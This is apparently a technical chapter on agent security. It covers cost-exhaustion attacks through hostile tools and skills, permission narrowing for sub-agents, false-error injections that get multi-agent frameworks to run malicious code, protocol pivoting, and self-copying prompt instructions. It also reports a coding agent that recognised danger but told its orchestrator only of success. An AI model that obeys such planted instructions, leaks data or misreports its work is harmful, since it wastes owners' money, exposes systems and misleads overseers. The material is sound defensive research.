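Repetition in λ_A uses the construct fixₙ, where n is the number of rounds allowed. It follows two rules, in which e is the body of the loop and v is the current input:

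- fix₀ e v → v
- fixₙ e v → e (λx. fixₙ₋₁ e x) v, for n > 0

In the second rule, the body receives the input and a function it can call to run another round. That function's limit is set to n − 1, and the body cannot raise it. When the limit reaches zero, the first rule returns the input unchanged and the loop ends.

Liu proves by induction that fixₙ stops after at most n rounds. When n is 0, it stops immediately. When n is larger, it runs one round and then at most n − 1 more. Liu also checked the core proofs with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

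The proof assumes that every model and tool call eventually returns, and that the body starts at most one further round each time. Real services do not guarantee the first assumption, so an implementation also needs a timeout on each call. The ordinary function types in λ_A do not enforce the second, because they do not count how often a function uses its argument. If the body starts two further rounds each time, the program still stops, but the maximum becomes 2ⁿ − 1, which is 1,048,575 for n = 20 and far too high to be useful.

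Liu also derives a cost limit of n times the price of the most expensive call. For 20 steps at $0.01 per call, Liu calculates a maximum of $0.20. However, one round can include both a model call and a tool call, and the paper's tests allow for two calls per round. If both cost $0.01, the maximum is $0.40, which also appears in the paper.

A checking tool based on λ_A looks for missing parts in the configuration files that many frameworks use to describe agents. Liu ran it on 835 such files from GitHub and classed 94.1% as structurally incomplete. Developers often supply the missing parts in Python code, so an incomplete file does not always mean a faulty agent. When Liu checked 50 of the reported errors by hand, only 27 were real. A version of the tool that also read the Python code removed 22 of the 23 false reports.

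The results for loops are more specific. The tool found 483 configurations without a terminate tool, which the model can call to end its work:

| How the loop could still end | Configurations |
|---|---|
| The framework handles termination | 300 |
| The file sets a maximum number of iterations | 95 |
| The tool found no other mechanism | 88 |

Liu describes the 88 configurations, about 10.5% of the total, as real risks. Some may have a limit in code that the tool did not read, so the number of unbounded agents is probably lower.

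The check can also pass an agent that has no effective limit. Having a terminate tool is enough to avoid the error, even though the model decides whether to call it, and a missing step limit produces only a warning. The agent's owner should treat that warning as an error unless the code or the framework sets a limit.

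## Limiting what loops and sub-agents can spend

An agent with an effective bound on every feedback path must eventually stop, but it can spend a lot of money before then. The bill depends mainly on how often the program resends the conversation, how much the tools return and how many sub-agents the agent starts. An attacker can raise the bill without stealing data or disrupting the task, so the owner may not notice until the invoice arrives.

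### The cost of resending the history

Because the program resends the whole conversation at every turn, the owner pays for early text many times. Suppose each turn adds t tokens. The first request contains t tokens, the second 2t and the nth nt, so n turns send this many in total:

t + 2t + … + nt = t × n(n + 1)/2

If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the agent resends the full history every time, it sends 55,000 tokens over 10 turns and 5.05 million over 100, about 92 times as many.

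A large tool result uses more tokens the earlier it arrives in a run. If run_tests adds a 20,000-token log to the conversation at the start of a 100-turn run, the program resends that log in almost every later request, for a total of nearly 2 million tokens. If the same log arrives just before the last request, it adds only 20,000 tokens.

Providers reduce the price by caching, which means storing the unchanged beginning of a prompt so that the model need not process it again. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store new text for five minutes and, on most models, 0.1 times the normal price to reuse it. If every request finds all the earlier text in the cache, n turns cost as much as this many tokens at the normal price:

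1.25tn + 0.1t × n(n − 1)/2

| Turns, at 1,000 tokens each | Without caching | With perfect caching |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55,000 | 17,000 |
| 100 | 5,050,000 | 620,000 |
| 1,000 | 500,500,000 | 51,200,000 |

Caching makes the 100-turn run about eight times cheaper, but in long runs the cost still grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. The discount is also uncertain. OpenAI takes up to 95% off reused input but warns that staying in one session does not guarantee a cache hit. If the assistant's test suite takes more than five minutes, Anthropic's shorter cache can expire before the next request, and Anthropic then charges for storing the whole conversation again.

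Caching does not reduce the cost of the text that the model writes. On OpenAI's price list, output from GPT-5.3-Codex costs eight times as much as fresh input and 80 times as much as cached input.

If the program shortens the conversation to keep every request below W tokens, n turns send at most nW tokens, so the total grows at most linearly with the number of turns. Shortening loses detail, however, and the next request costs more because the shortened text no longer matches the cached copy.

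### Fan-out

Sub-agents multiply the number of tool calls further. If each agent starts b sub-agents and the tree goes d layers below the first agent, there are 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ agents in total. With three sub-agents per agent and a depth of four, that is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents. At 20 tool calls each, they make 2,420 calls. With a depth of one, there are 4 agents and 80 calls.

A limit on each agent does not limit the total across all agents, because every copy of an agent starts with a new count. Without a depth limit, copies can keep starting more copies indefinitely.

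A depth limit ends the chain but can leave the total number of calls very high. With a depth of four and 20 calls per agent, every agent above the bottom layer could use all its calls to start copies, producing 168,421 agents and more than 3.3 million calls. At a depth of one, which is Codex's default, the worst case falls to 21 agents and 420 calls. A low depth limit is an easy safeguard to set, but it prevents a sub-agent from dividing a large job further.

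### One budget for the whole tree

A shared budget limits the total directly. The program outside the model keeps a balance for each agent and applies four rules:

1. The main agent starts with B units, where B is a whole number.
2. Every model or tool call costs at least one whole unit, and the program refuses a call that the agent cannot pay for.
3. An agent that starts a sub-agent pays for that call and also gives the sub-agent a whole number of units from its own balance.
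4. When a sub-agent finishes, its unused units return to its parent.

To prove that the limit holds, let U be the sum of all the balances, so that U = B at the start. Each call lowers U by at least one. Giving units to a sub-agent, or taking them back, only moves them between balances and leaves U unchanged. No rule raises U, and U cannot fall below zero, so all the agents together make at most B calls, whatever the shape of the tree.

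The charge for starting a sub-agent is essential. Without it, an agent could pass its whole balance to a copy, the copy could do the same, and the chain would never end because U would never fall.

With 200 units, for example, the assistant might give 40 each to three sub-agents. Starting them uses another three units, which leaves the assistant with 77. A sub-agent that starts its own helpers has to give them units from its 40, so the total stays at 200.

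The program has to check the remaining budget and deduct from it in a single step, or two sub-agents running in parallel could both use the last unit. If the units are tokens, the program also can't know how many a reply will use until the model has written it. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a ledger that reserves enough tokens for the full input and the longest permitted output before each model call, then returns the unused ones. The budget holds only if the provider counts tokens correctly and enforces the output limit.

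Someone also has to choose each sub-agent's share. A sub-agent with too little may fail while another finishes with unused units. If all agents draw on one common pool, nobody has to guess the shares, and the same proof applies, but one runaway sub-agent can use up the whole pool.

### Tools that draw out a run

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed how a hostile tool can drive up an agent's total token use without exceeding the limit on any one reply. They built MCP servers whose tools respond to each call by requesting another, and each call requires the model to write a long argument. At the last step, the tool returns the correct result, and the agent can finish the user's task. A cap of M tokens per reply doesn't prevent this, because n replies can still contain nM tokens.

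The researchers tested six models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and Qwen3 32B, on single-tool tasks from the benchmarks ToolBench and BFCL. They simulated the agent, and the tools returned canned data. Average output per task rose 66- to 658-fold. The largest increase was for Mistral Large on BFCL, from 87 tokens to 57,255. That factor is so large partly because the normal runs were short, and it counts only output tokens, so an owner's total bill would not necessarily rise 658-fold.

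The attack is hard to notice when the task still succeeds. With Llama on ToolBench, 96.2% of attacked runs both solved the task and showed the costly behaviour, compared with a success rate of 98.1% without the attack. This gap of 1.9 percentage points was the smallest, and the gaps for the other combinations of model and benchmark ranged from 5.5 to 19.1 points. Because the text contained nothing harmful, two safety classifiers that read the full record of each run flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, as did a prompt asking the model to check its own behaviour.

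A tool can also prolong a run without withholding anything. In *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is a customer of a company that pays for its agent's model calls. The customer supplies a tool that truthfully reports whether a background job, such as synchronising a staff directory, has finished, and asks the agent to confirm that the job is done before stopping. If new updates keep arriving, the tool will always report that the job is unfinished.

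Control experiments with the model Qwen3.8-27B show that this is a conjunctive dependency, meaning that all of its conditions must hold. The model was asked to create a channel and post a message within 40 turns.

| Condition | Median tool calls |
|---|---|
| Status tool added, ordinary request | 4 |
| Request for confirmation, no status tool | 7 |
| Both, with no new updates | 5 |
| Both, with updates that keep arriving | 40, at the turn limit |

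When Yu and colleagues raised the limit to 200 iterations, the agent used 200 calls. The original task's checks still passed because the agent had created the channel and posted a message in every run. Claude Sonnet 5, given a tool and request made for it, stopped by itself after 26 calls. The background updates were simulated and the tasks were selected, so the results do not show how often a real service would stay unfinished long enough to cause so many repeated calls.

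One of the controls also suggests a repair, which is to fix the target so that the stopping condition can be met. When the tool checked only whether the updates present at the first query had finished, the agent stopped normally after a median of 22 calls, even though newer updates were waiting. A fixed target also helps when there is no attacker. For example, if the assistant has to see the tests pass while colleagues keep committing broken code, its owner can tell it to test one particular version.

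### Results on a deployed agent

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report smaller increases from an attack on a working installation of the open-source agent OpenClaw. They installed a hostile skill that demands several rounds of supposed verification before it returns an ordinary result, and ran it on their own accounts with Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Input was 2.74 to 16.40 times that of an ordinary request, depending on the model and the strength of the attack.

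The difference from the simulated agent is partly due to what the researchers counted. Zhou and colleagues measured output against very short honest replies, while Dong and colleagues measured input, which for a real agent already includes many thousands of tokens of instructions and tool descriptions on a simple request. The models also had a shell, and some saved output tokens by writing a small script to produce the long arguments instead of writing them out. The program still had to resend the history in the extra rounds.

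Most of this input came from the cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the increases under the strongest attack change as follows:

| Model | Increase in input tokens | Increase if cached tokens cost a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.4 times | 16.4 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1 times | 3.1 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.9 times | 2.3 times |

Caching lowered Gemini's bill in both the honest and the attacked run, but it did not reduce the factor between them, because the cache held about the same share of the input in each. Caching may matter more for the status-tool attack. In a comparison of attacks by Yu and colleagues, total tokens rose by a median factor of 8.70, but by an estimated factor of only 1.62 if each run's repeated history is counted once.

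The deployed attack did little financial damage. At list prices without cache discounts, the most expensive case was a Claude run that cost about $1.01 instead of $0.19 and failed to return the expected result. Larger losses would need many runs, which is plausible if an agent uses the skill on a schedule.

### Limits on calls, tokens, time and money

Any of the common limits will stop a run eventually, but each leaves a different route to a large bill.

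| Limit on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Tool calls | A few calls return huge results, which the program then resends |
| Tokens | A paid tool runs up charges, or a slow one occupies a machine |
| Time | Many sub-agents spend heavily in parallel |
| Money | The charge arrives after the call, so the run overshoots unless the program reserves funds first |

An owner needs more than one spending limit, each covering the whole tree of agents. Token limits should include input, since re-sent history can account for most of it.

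Setting a limit tightly matters as much as having one. Zhou and colleagues found that caps on tokens and calls limited how many their attack could use but did not prevent it, because the attacked agent used whatever the cap allowed. The largest possible increase is therefore the limit divided by normal use. For the status-tool task, which normally took five calls, a limit of 40 permitted an eightfold increase and a limit of 200 permitted a fortyfold increase. If an owner sets a high limit to allow for rare long tasks, an attacker can use all of it on any short task, so it is worth setting separate limits for different kinds of task.

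### Detecting a run that makes no progress

A program can also stop a run early when it seems to be making no progress. The simplest check looks for identical calls or repeated errors. It catches an assistant that repeatedly runs the same failing test, but a hostile tool can evade it by changing some detail at each step, such as requesting step 4 and then step 5, so that the run appears to be progressing.

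A stronger check is whether anything outside the agent has changed, such as a file or an order record, regardless of what the tool reports. This would expose a tool that only returns requests for more steps. It can also stop legitimate work, since an agent that reads 30 files to find a bug changes nothing until it writes the fix, and an agent waiting for a slow job looks much the same. A failed progress check is therefore best treated as a reason to pause and investigate, with a fixed budget as a backup in case the checks miss something.

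### Bounded Autonomy

Chen and colleagues combined these measures in one design, meant for companies that run the same kinds of task repeatedly:

1. Before the run, the company's software divides the task into fixed subtasks. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but cannot add new ones.
2. When the earlier subtasks it depends on are complete, a subtask receives a token budget once. Honest past runs determine its size, and neither a retry nor a restart renews it.
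3. A gateway handles every model and tool call. It keeps the token ledger and looks for repeated calls, repeated errors and a lack of real change.
4. If a subtask runs out of tokens or stalls, it may continue from a recovery pool. In the experiments the pool held 10% of the total and allowed three attempts per run. Nothing refills it.

The software verifies each subtask in the application's own records, so the agent cannot unlock the next budget merely by claiming success.

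The researchers tested the design on 127 tasks, mostly from airlines, shops, telecoms and banking. The comparison agent divided tasks into subtasks in the same way but had no budgets, gateway or recovery pool. Without an attack, task success with Qwen3.8-Flash was 76% for both agents. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it was 86% for the defended agent and 83% for the comparison agent. Average token use differed by less than 2% with either model.

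The benefit under attack varied. These are the results with Qwen at the highest strength of each attack:

| Attack | Tokens without defence | Tokens with defence | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four large texts that stay in the conversation | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | – | 3 points lower |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

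The design handles the oversized result best, because the gateway counts the next request before sending it and can refuse one that exceeds the remaining budget. Against the false errors, the design saved only 5% of the tokens, but there was less to save because an ordinary task already used about 179,000. The trade-off was clearest with the large texts, where the defence cut spending by 22.5% and success fell by 14 percentage points.

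Only 21% to 31% of attacked tasks succeeded without the recovery pool, depending on the attack, compared with 55% to 64% with it. With strict budgets alone, the attacker would have caused failed tasks instead of large bills, which may suit the attacker just as well.

These tests used fixed attacks that did not adapt to the budgets. None included a tool that withholds its result or a truthful status tool, so the design is untested against those, although its token cap would still apply. The design also needs tasks that someone can divide in advance and verify from trustworthy records. A flight refund fits those requirements better than the seven-tool assistant's bug repairs, which rarely follow a fixed plan and would be verified by tests the assistant can rewrite.

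### Stopping honest work

Any limit low enough to matter will sometimes stop a legitimate run. If an owner sets the limit at the 95th percentile of past runs, about one similar run in twenty will exceed it. Separate limits on many small steps stop legitimate runs more often. If each of a task's ten steps has an independent 5% chance of exceeding its limit, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by basing the budget on the most demanding subtask of each past task, then adding a margin.

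Past runs are a poor guide to setting limits when the work changes. A repository that doubles in size needs longer searches, and a hard bug may be worth ten times the usual effort. When a run nears its limit, the owner can look at what it has achieved and approve more budget. The approval has to come from a person or from code that the agent cannot influence, because a limit that the model can extend itself is not an effective bound. If requests are frequent, owners will soon approve them without reading them.

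### Runs cut off midway

A limit can also stop an agent at a bad moment. The agent may have changed only three of the five files that a repair needs, or told a customer about a fix it never finished. Its sub-agents may still be working after it has stopped. An attacker who can waste the budget may be able to influence when the run stops, for example after the agent has deleted an old file but before it has written the new one.

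Retrying the run is not always safe. If send_message times out, the message may have gone out even though no confirmation came back, and a second attempt could send it twice. Chen and colleagues sort interrupted actions by what the application's records show:

- If an action did not happen, the agent may try it again with its original permissions.
- If it succeeded, the system keeps the result and does not repeat the action.
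- If the outcome is unknown, the system has to establish it before any retry. When it cannot, it forbids the retry.

The gateway also keeps an interrupted call's reserved tokens out of the available balance until it determines how many the call used, so further attempts cannot use tokens that the interrupted call may have already used.

Owners can make interruptions less harmful by having the assistant make its changes in a separate branch (an isolated copy of the code), which they can discard if the run stops early. The assistant can also postpone irreversible actions, such as sending a message, until the repair has passed its tests. The program should stop all sub-agents along with the main agent and reserve a small part of the budget for recording which actions finished, which failed and which remain uncertain.

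## Tracing authority through sub-agents and handoffs

A shared budget limits how much a tree of agents can do, but it does not record whom each agent is acting for. When one agent passes work to another, the second agent may not learn who first asked for an action, what the action was for, or which data shaped the request. Without that information, the second agent cannot tell whether an order came from an owner or a stranger.

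Suppose a maintainer asks the seven-tool assistant to investigate a bug report in which the reporter claims to need the private deployment settings to reproduce the fault. The assistant calls ask_subagent and, in the task message, tells the copy to read the settings and send them to the reporter.

| | What the assistant's context contains | What the copy receives |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The maintainer asked for an investigation, and a stranger asked for the settings | Its parent asks for the settings |
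| Purpose | Finding the cause of a bug | Whatever the parent chose to mention |
| Data behind the request | A bug report, returned by read_issue | Nothing, unless the parent includes it |

The stranger's request reached the assistant inside a tool result, which gave the assistant some reason to treat it as data. The assistant became a confused deputy when it passed the request to the copy as a task. The copy trusts the assistant and receives the request in the place where it expects legitimate orders.

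The program that runs the agents can preserve some of the information lost in a handoff by attaching the maintainer's original request to every task message, along with the taint labels of everything in the parent's context. The copy's send_message call would then have both the untrusted and the confidential label. But almost every task that the assistant delegates after reading a bug report would also be labeled untrusted, including legitimate ones.

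### Three rules for a sub-agent's permissions

A designer also has to decide which permissions a sub-agent gets. It could receive all of its parent's permissions, or it could have a fixed set of its own. A stricter rule gives it only the permissions that its parent has, that it has itself and that the task needs:

P(child) = P(parent) ∩ P(own) ∩ P(task)

The rules differ most clearly in a chain of agents with different jobs. Suppose the assistant, which has all seven tools, hands the bug report to an investigator, which can ask a messenger for help. The investigator's own tools are read_issue, read_file and ask_subagent, and the messenger's are read_file and send_message. The investigator needs only its own three tools to find the cause of the bug. The table shows what each agent can use under each rule.

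| Agent | Parent's permissions in full | Own permissions | Intersection, narrowed to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | All seven tools | All seven tools | All seven tools |
| Investigator | All seven tools | read_issue, read_file, ask_subagent | read_issue, read_file, ask_subagent |
| Messenger | All seven tools | read_file, send_message | read_file |
| Can the chain leak the settings? | Yes | Yes | No |

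The investigator reads the hostile report and tries to send the settings to its author. If it has the parent's full permissions, it can do so alone. If it has only its own permissions, it can't send anything itself, but it can ask the messenger to send the settings. This second rule lets an agent obtain through a helper what its owner withheld from it, even though each agent has few tools. Under the intersection rule, the messenger loses send_message because the investigator never had it.

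The intersection rule also blocks legitimate work. If the investigator needs to ask the reporter which version failed, the messenger cannot send the question. The owner could add send_message to the task's permissions, but then the leak becomes possible again unless the permission also restricts the recipient and the content. Someone other than the model has to define those permissions, because a model that has read the hostile report might include whatever was requested in it.

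Restricting a sub-agent's permissions doesn't protect the agent above it. For example, the investigator can report that the fix requires sending the settings to the reporter, and the assistant, which has all seven tools, may then send them.

### Credentials that can only be narrowed

To enforce the intersection rule across several services, a system needs credentials that each agent can restrict before passing them on, but that no recipient can widen. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) designed such a credential in *Macaroons*. A macaroon is a token with a list of conditions, called caveats, such as "read only" or "expires in ten minutes".

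The design uses HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a key and a text. Nobody can produce the right code without the key or work back from the code to the key. A service with secret key k issues a token with identifier id and signature s₀, and each added caveat cᵢ changes the signature:

- s₀ = HMAC(k, id)
- sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

The holder receives the identifier, the caveats and only the latest signature. To add a caveat, the holder uses that signature as the key for the next signature, without contacting the service. Removing the last caveat would require the previous signature, which the holder cannot compute from the current one. The service has k, so it can recompute the whole series of signatures and check that the request meets every caveat.

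In the chain of three agents, the assistant's program could start with a token for the repository and add "read only" before handing it to the investigator. The investigator's program could then add "only the tests folder" before passing the token to the third agent. Even if hostile text completely controlled the third agent, that agent could not use the token to write a file or read the settings.

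This protection has two gaps. First, the caveats on the repository token do not restrict a mail password that the messenger already has. The owner has to make sub-agents act only with credentials they receive for the task, which is Hardy's remedy for the compiler. Second, anyone who obtains an ordinary macaroon can use it, so the program should keep the broader tokens out of the model's context.

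Other proposals extend OAuth, the standard that many websites use to give one program limited access to a user's account. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) lets a token identify both the user and the program acting for that user, along with earlier programs in the chain. The standard requires services to ignore those earlier programs when deciding whether to allow a request, so the list can help a later investigation but does not restrict access. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding credentials that identify the agent and record what its user authorised it to do.

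These credentials can record who asked and limit what an agent may do, but they do not show which data led the model to make a request. A token with the maintainer's name would be equally valid for a call the maintainer wanted and for one prompted by the bug report.

### Running hostile code through false error reports

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes attacks that exploit the flow of reports back to a more powerful agent. The paper tests AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for systems in which several agents share a task. In most of the configurations, an agent called an orchestrator assigns the work and decides which agent acts next.

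The attacker controls only a file or webpage that the user asks the system to open. In it, the attacker imitates an error message and claims that the system must run a file to view the content. An agent that can only read files returns this message as its result. The orchestrator treats the message as a status report from a trusted agent and asks a code-running agent to solve the supposed problem. This flexibility in responding to errors also helps these systems recover from real ones.

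In the main test, a webpage led the system to download a second file containing code that would give the attacker control of the computer. The researchers modified the code-running agent to record the attempt instead of carrying it out. They ran each combination of three kinds of false error and two wordings of the user's request ten times, for 60 trials per model and configuration. The table shows how often the system tried to run the code.

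| Framework and configuration | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, orchestrator with a task ledger | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, orchestrator without a ledger | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, agents in a fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | – | – |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper reports configuration averages of 45% to 64%, but its individual results imply a range of about 49% to 77%. It also seems to have swapped AutoGen's averages with those for a malicious local file. Giving the agents a fixed order did not help, probably because the code-running agent still had a turn.

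GPT-4o never ran the code when the user asked for it directly, and it refused outright in 72% of those trials. Testing one model with an openly harmful request would therefore have given the wrong impression of the whole system. In one CrewAI run, the coding agent recognised the danger and wrote a warning into the code, but it reported only success to the orchestrator, which ordered the code to run. The warning was lost in the handoff, as was the origin of the stranger's request.

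Triedman and colleagues argue that the attack differs from indirect prompt injection, because three older injection templates almost never worked on the same systems. It is still prompt injection under the definition used here, since a model follows text in the data it reads. But the comparison shows that a system's resistance to known wordings is weak evidence that it will resist a false status report.

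The four models date from 2024, and the experiment included no defences. Jha, Triedman and colleagues later tested defences that use a model to check whether each step serves the user's original goal. In *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), they found versions of the attack that evaded these checks even when advanced models performed them.

### When the other agent is hostile

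In that experiment, all the agents were honest. An agent may also work with one that belongs to someone else, often through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents that Google announced in April 2025. An orchestrator chooses a partner partly by how that partner describes its own abilities. The Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate How MCP Prompt Injection Can Be Used* (2025) reports the security company Trustwave's finding that a rogue agent could attract every request by falsely describing its abilities. The malicious tools in *Les Dissonances* were selected in the same way.

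Unlike a planted bug report, a hostile agent can also adapt as it goes. DCOD's *Agents IA en dérive* (2025) reports two demonstrations by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In both, a financial assistant that could see a portfolio and buy shares consulted a second agent for news summaries. In the first, the second agent asked plausible questions until the assistant had revealed its recent history and list of tools. In the second, it got the assistant to take an action the user had not requested. The user would normally see only the assistant's final answer, so the owner needs a log of the messages between the agents.

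### The dispute over protocol pivoting

An agent that uses MCP for tools and A2A for delegation can pass a hostile instruction from one protocol to the other. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, calls this protocol pivoting. His preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) presented it in May as a new class of attack. A draft he wrote for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, lists him as Syed. There, Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, describes four steps:

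1. An agent reads content that contains a hostile instruction.
2. The instruction leads the agent to call an MCP tool that contacts an internal service.
3. The agent delegates a task to a second agent through A2A, and the second agent inherits the first one's trust.
4. The second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

Reports in October 2026 made passing hostile instructions from one agent to the next look like an established attack on large organisations. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes demonstrations on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase and others. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, on the French site Developpez, gives a similar account.

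Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organisations repaired server-side request forgery in their MCP servers. A server with this flaw requests an address supplied by an agent without checking where it leads, so whoever steers the agent can reach machines inside the organisation's network. According to Mohiuddin, one of two similar tools at JPMorgan checked addresses against a list of approved domains, while the other fetched any address.

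Google's own record, reproduced in OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), rates the flaw in its MCP Toolbox at 8.0 out of 10. A malicious prompt could make the toolbox follow redirects without checking their destination. The record mentions no second agent or other protocol. For the fixes at the other four organisations, Stanciuc relies on Mohiuddin's account. His June draft does not demonstrate the full chain either. It reports tests of his scanner only on purpose-built servers and leaves cross-protocol attacks for further analysis.

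Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec disputes that this is a new class and considers it a form of prompt injection. The idea also predates the preprint. In March 2026, *AI agents as attack pivots* (Schneider, 2026) described how attackers could move between isolated systems through an agent's delegated authority. Vervier's view fits the mechanism better, since hostile text enters as prompt injection and the second agent then trusts a confused deputy. Mohiuddin still has a practical point, because a team that secures each protocol separately can miss an edge between them.

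To fix the known flaws, Syed recommends that the server check the IP address when it connects, and again after every redirect. An earlier check is not enough, because an attacker can make a web address lead to a public machine during the check and to an internal one afterwards. The seven-tool assistant's fetch_page needs this protection if it runs inside a private network.

### Instructions that copy themselves

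A hostile instruction can also include a request to pass it on. It spreads if an agent reads it, follows it, and writes a copy where another agent will read it.

The first demonstrations of self-copying prompts date from 2024. One such prompt, Morris II, named after an early internet worm, spread through a simulated company email system and extracted confidential data. Lee and Tiwari, who called this kind of attack prompt infection, found that it led groups of agents using GPT-4o to take harmful actions in over 80% of cases.

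Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, from Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL, published a larger study, *Mind Viruses*, in August 2026. Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026) describes the study's two simulated settings. In one, six agents worked together on code. In the other, agents were arranged in a chain, and the researchers erased each agent's context after it briefly interacted with the next. Every agent had its own sandbox but kept certain files between sessions, and the program loaded these files into the agent's standing instructions.

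One of these files, SOUL.md, which describes the agent's character, was used in 88% of the attempts to pass an instruction on, and 55% of those attempts infected the next agent. The other 12% used ordinary working files, and about 17% of those succeeded. A file that the program automatically treats as instructions is therefore a much more dangerous carrier than one the agent just happens to read.

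In a separate test, the researchers deleted every file except SOUL.md at each of 20 hand-overs. All four instructions that called for a practical action, such as deleting files or secretly changing code, remained after the last hand-over. Some had changed and become better at infecting new agents.

Susceptibility depended on the setting as well as the model. In the coding team, GPT-5.4 ignored an instruction that promoted AI supremacy, but in the chain it was as vulnerable as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the hostile text in its own file, deleted it and warned the agent it was working with. Agents with a queue of coding tasks spread instructions less than agents with an empty SOUL.md. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Authored Study Finds AI 'Mind Viruses' That Spread Between Agents*, harmful instructions spread less effectively than benign ones.

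A one-paragraph warning in the agents' standing instructions stopped nearly all the spread. The researchers tried to defeat it on Claude Haiku 4.5 with more than 150 attack variants over 15 rounds, and none infected more than one agent in the chain. The warning worked better than most of the defensive prompts in STAC and adds almost no overhead. But the adaptive test covered only one model, and an instruction that infects only one agent can still delete that agent's files.

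An infection may also stay hidden for a while. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* describes eight simulated worlds, each running ten agents for 16 days. Some agents recognised hostile content and warned others, but kept interacting with it. In one case, agents revisited a malicious address from memory about 46 hours after the attack. An owner who tests the agents immediately after an incident could wrongly conclude they are clean, so the owner should also inspect everything the agents have stored.

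### Estimating whether an instruction will spread

A simple calculation shows how the number of connections affects the spread. Suppose each infected agent reaches k others, and each of those has a probability p of becoming infected and passing the instruction on. The average number of new cases per case is:

R = k × p

When p = 0.3, R is 1.2 with four recipients and 0.9 with three. The table shows the results of starting with one infected agent.

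| | Three recipients | Four recipients |
|---|---|---|
| New cases per case | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Average new cases in the tenth round | 0.35 | 6.2 |
| Chance that the spread eventually dies out | 100% | About 60% |
| Average total number of cases | 10 | Grows without limit |

Removing one connection per agent can therefore decide whether an outbreak grows. Even with four recipients, most outbreaks die out, usually within the first few rounds, because there is a 24% chance (0.7⁴) that none of a case's four recipients passes the instruction on. An owner who sees one attempt fail can't assume that the next one will fail too.

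The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- Every agent has the same number of recipients and the same probability of passing the instruction on.
- Each recipient's response is independent of the others.
- The recipients are always new agents, so the network never runs out of uninfected ones.
- The instruction does not change, and nobody removes it.

Real systems break these assumptions. The spread slows in a small team because agents soon contact others that are already infected, but a shared file can speed it up by reaching every agent at once. Agents that run on the same model are also likely to respond the same way, so an instruction may infect nearly all of them or almost none.

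The *Mind Viruses* results suggest that an average probability can mislead. If every hand-over had an independent 55% chance of success, an instruction would survive 20 of them about six times in a million. All four practical instructions survived, so some must have had a much higher success rate than the average, or the agents had several chances to pass them on. An owner should therefore base the limit on the most infectious instruction found in testing. At p = 0.55, as few as two recipients give R = 1.1.

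The relevant connections include shared stores as well as direct messages. The owner can reduce these connections by giving each agent its own notes and making the files that hold standing instructions read-only. Agents could then no longer update those instructions from experience, and one agent's useful discoveries would reach the others more slowly.

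## Testing whether a path can be exploited

A path in the graph is only a hypothesis about what an agent could do. The chain read_issue → write_file → run_tests connects a stranger's bug report to code execution, but it does harm only if three more conditions hold:

- The model makes these calls in this order. It may never do so in normal work.
- The stranger's text fits every argument it has to pass through. If write_file accepts only documentation files, for example, the test suite will never run the text.
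- No guard blocks a call along the way.

Many paths fail at least one of these conditions. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a new testing tool with LLMSmith, an older tool that finds paths by analyzing an agent's code. On 20 applications, LLMSmith reported 10 real vulnerabilities and 332 false ones. In the false reports, the path often existed, but the user could not control what reached its end.

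Agents regularly follow other vulnerable paths without any attacker. In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 633 published skills on agents in which they had already found vulnerabilities. The agent followed one of the vulnerable paths in 743 of 2,963 trials (25.1%).

### The test procedure

A tester can check one path at a time:

1. Choose a path and write down what would count as success.
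2. Build a sandbox with the same model, tools, prompts and guards as the real agent, but with invented data, test accounts and no route to real recipients.
3. Give the agent a realistic task that should lead it along the path, and record the trace. If the agent leaves the path, find out where and why.
4. Place a harmless marker at the source. A marker is a unique string or action that occurs nowhere else in the system.
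5. Look for the marker at the sink, and check separately whether it had an effect.
6. Reset everything and repeat the run with neutral text in place of the marker. If the same effect appears, the marker did not cause it.

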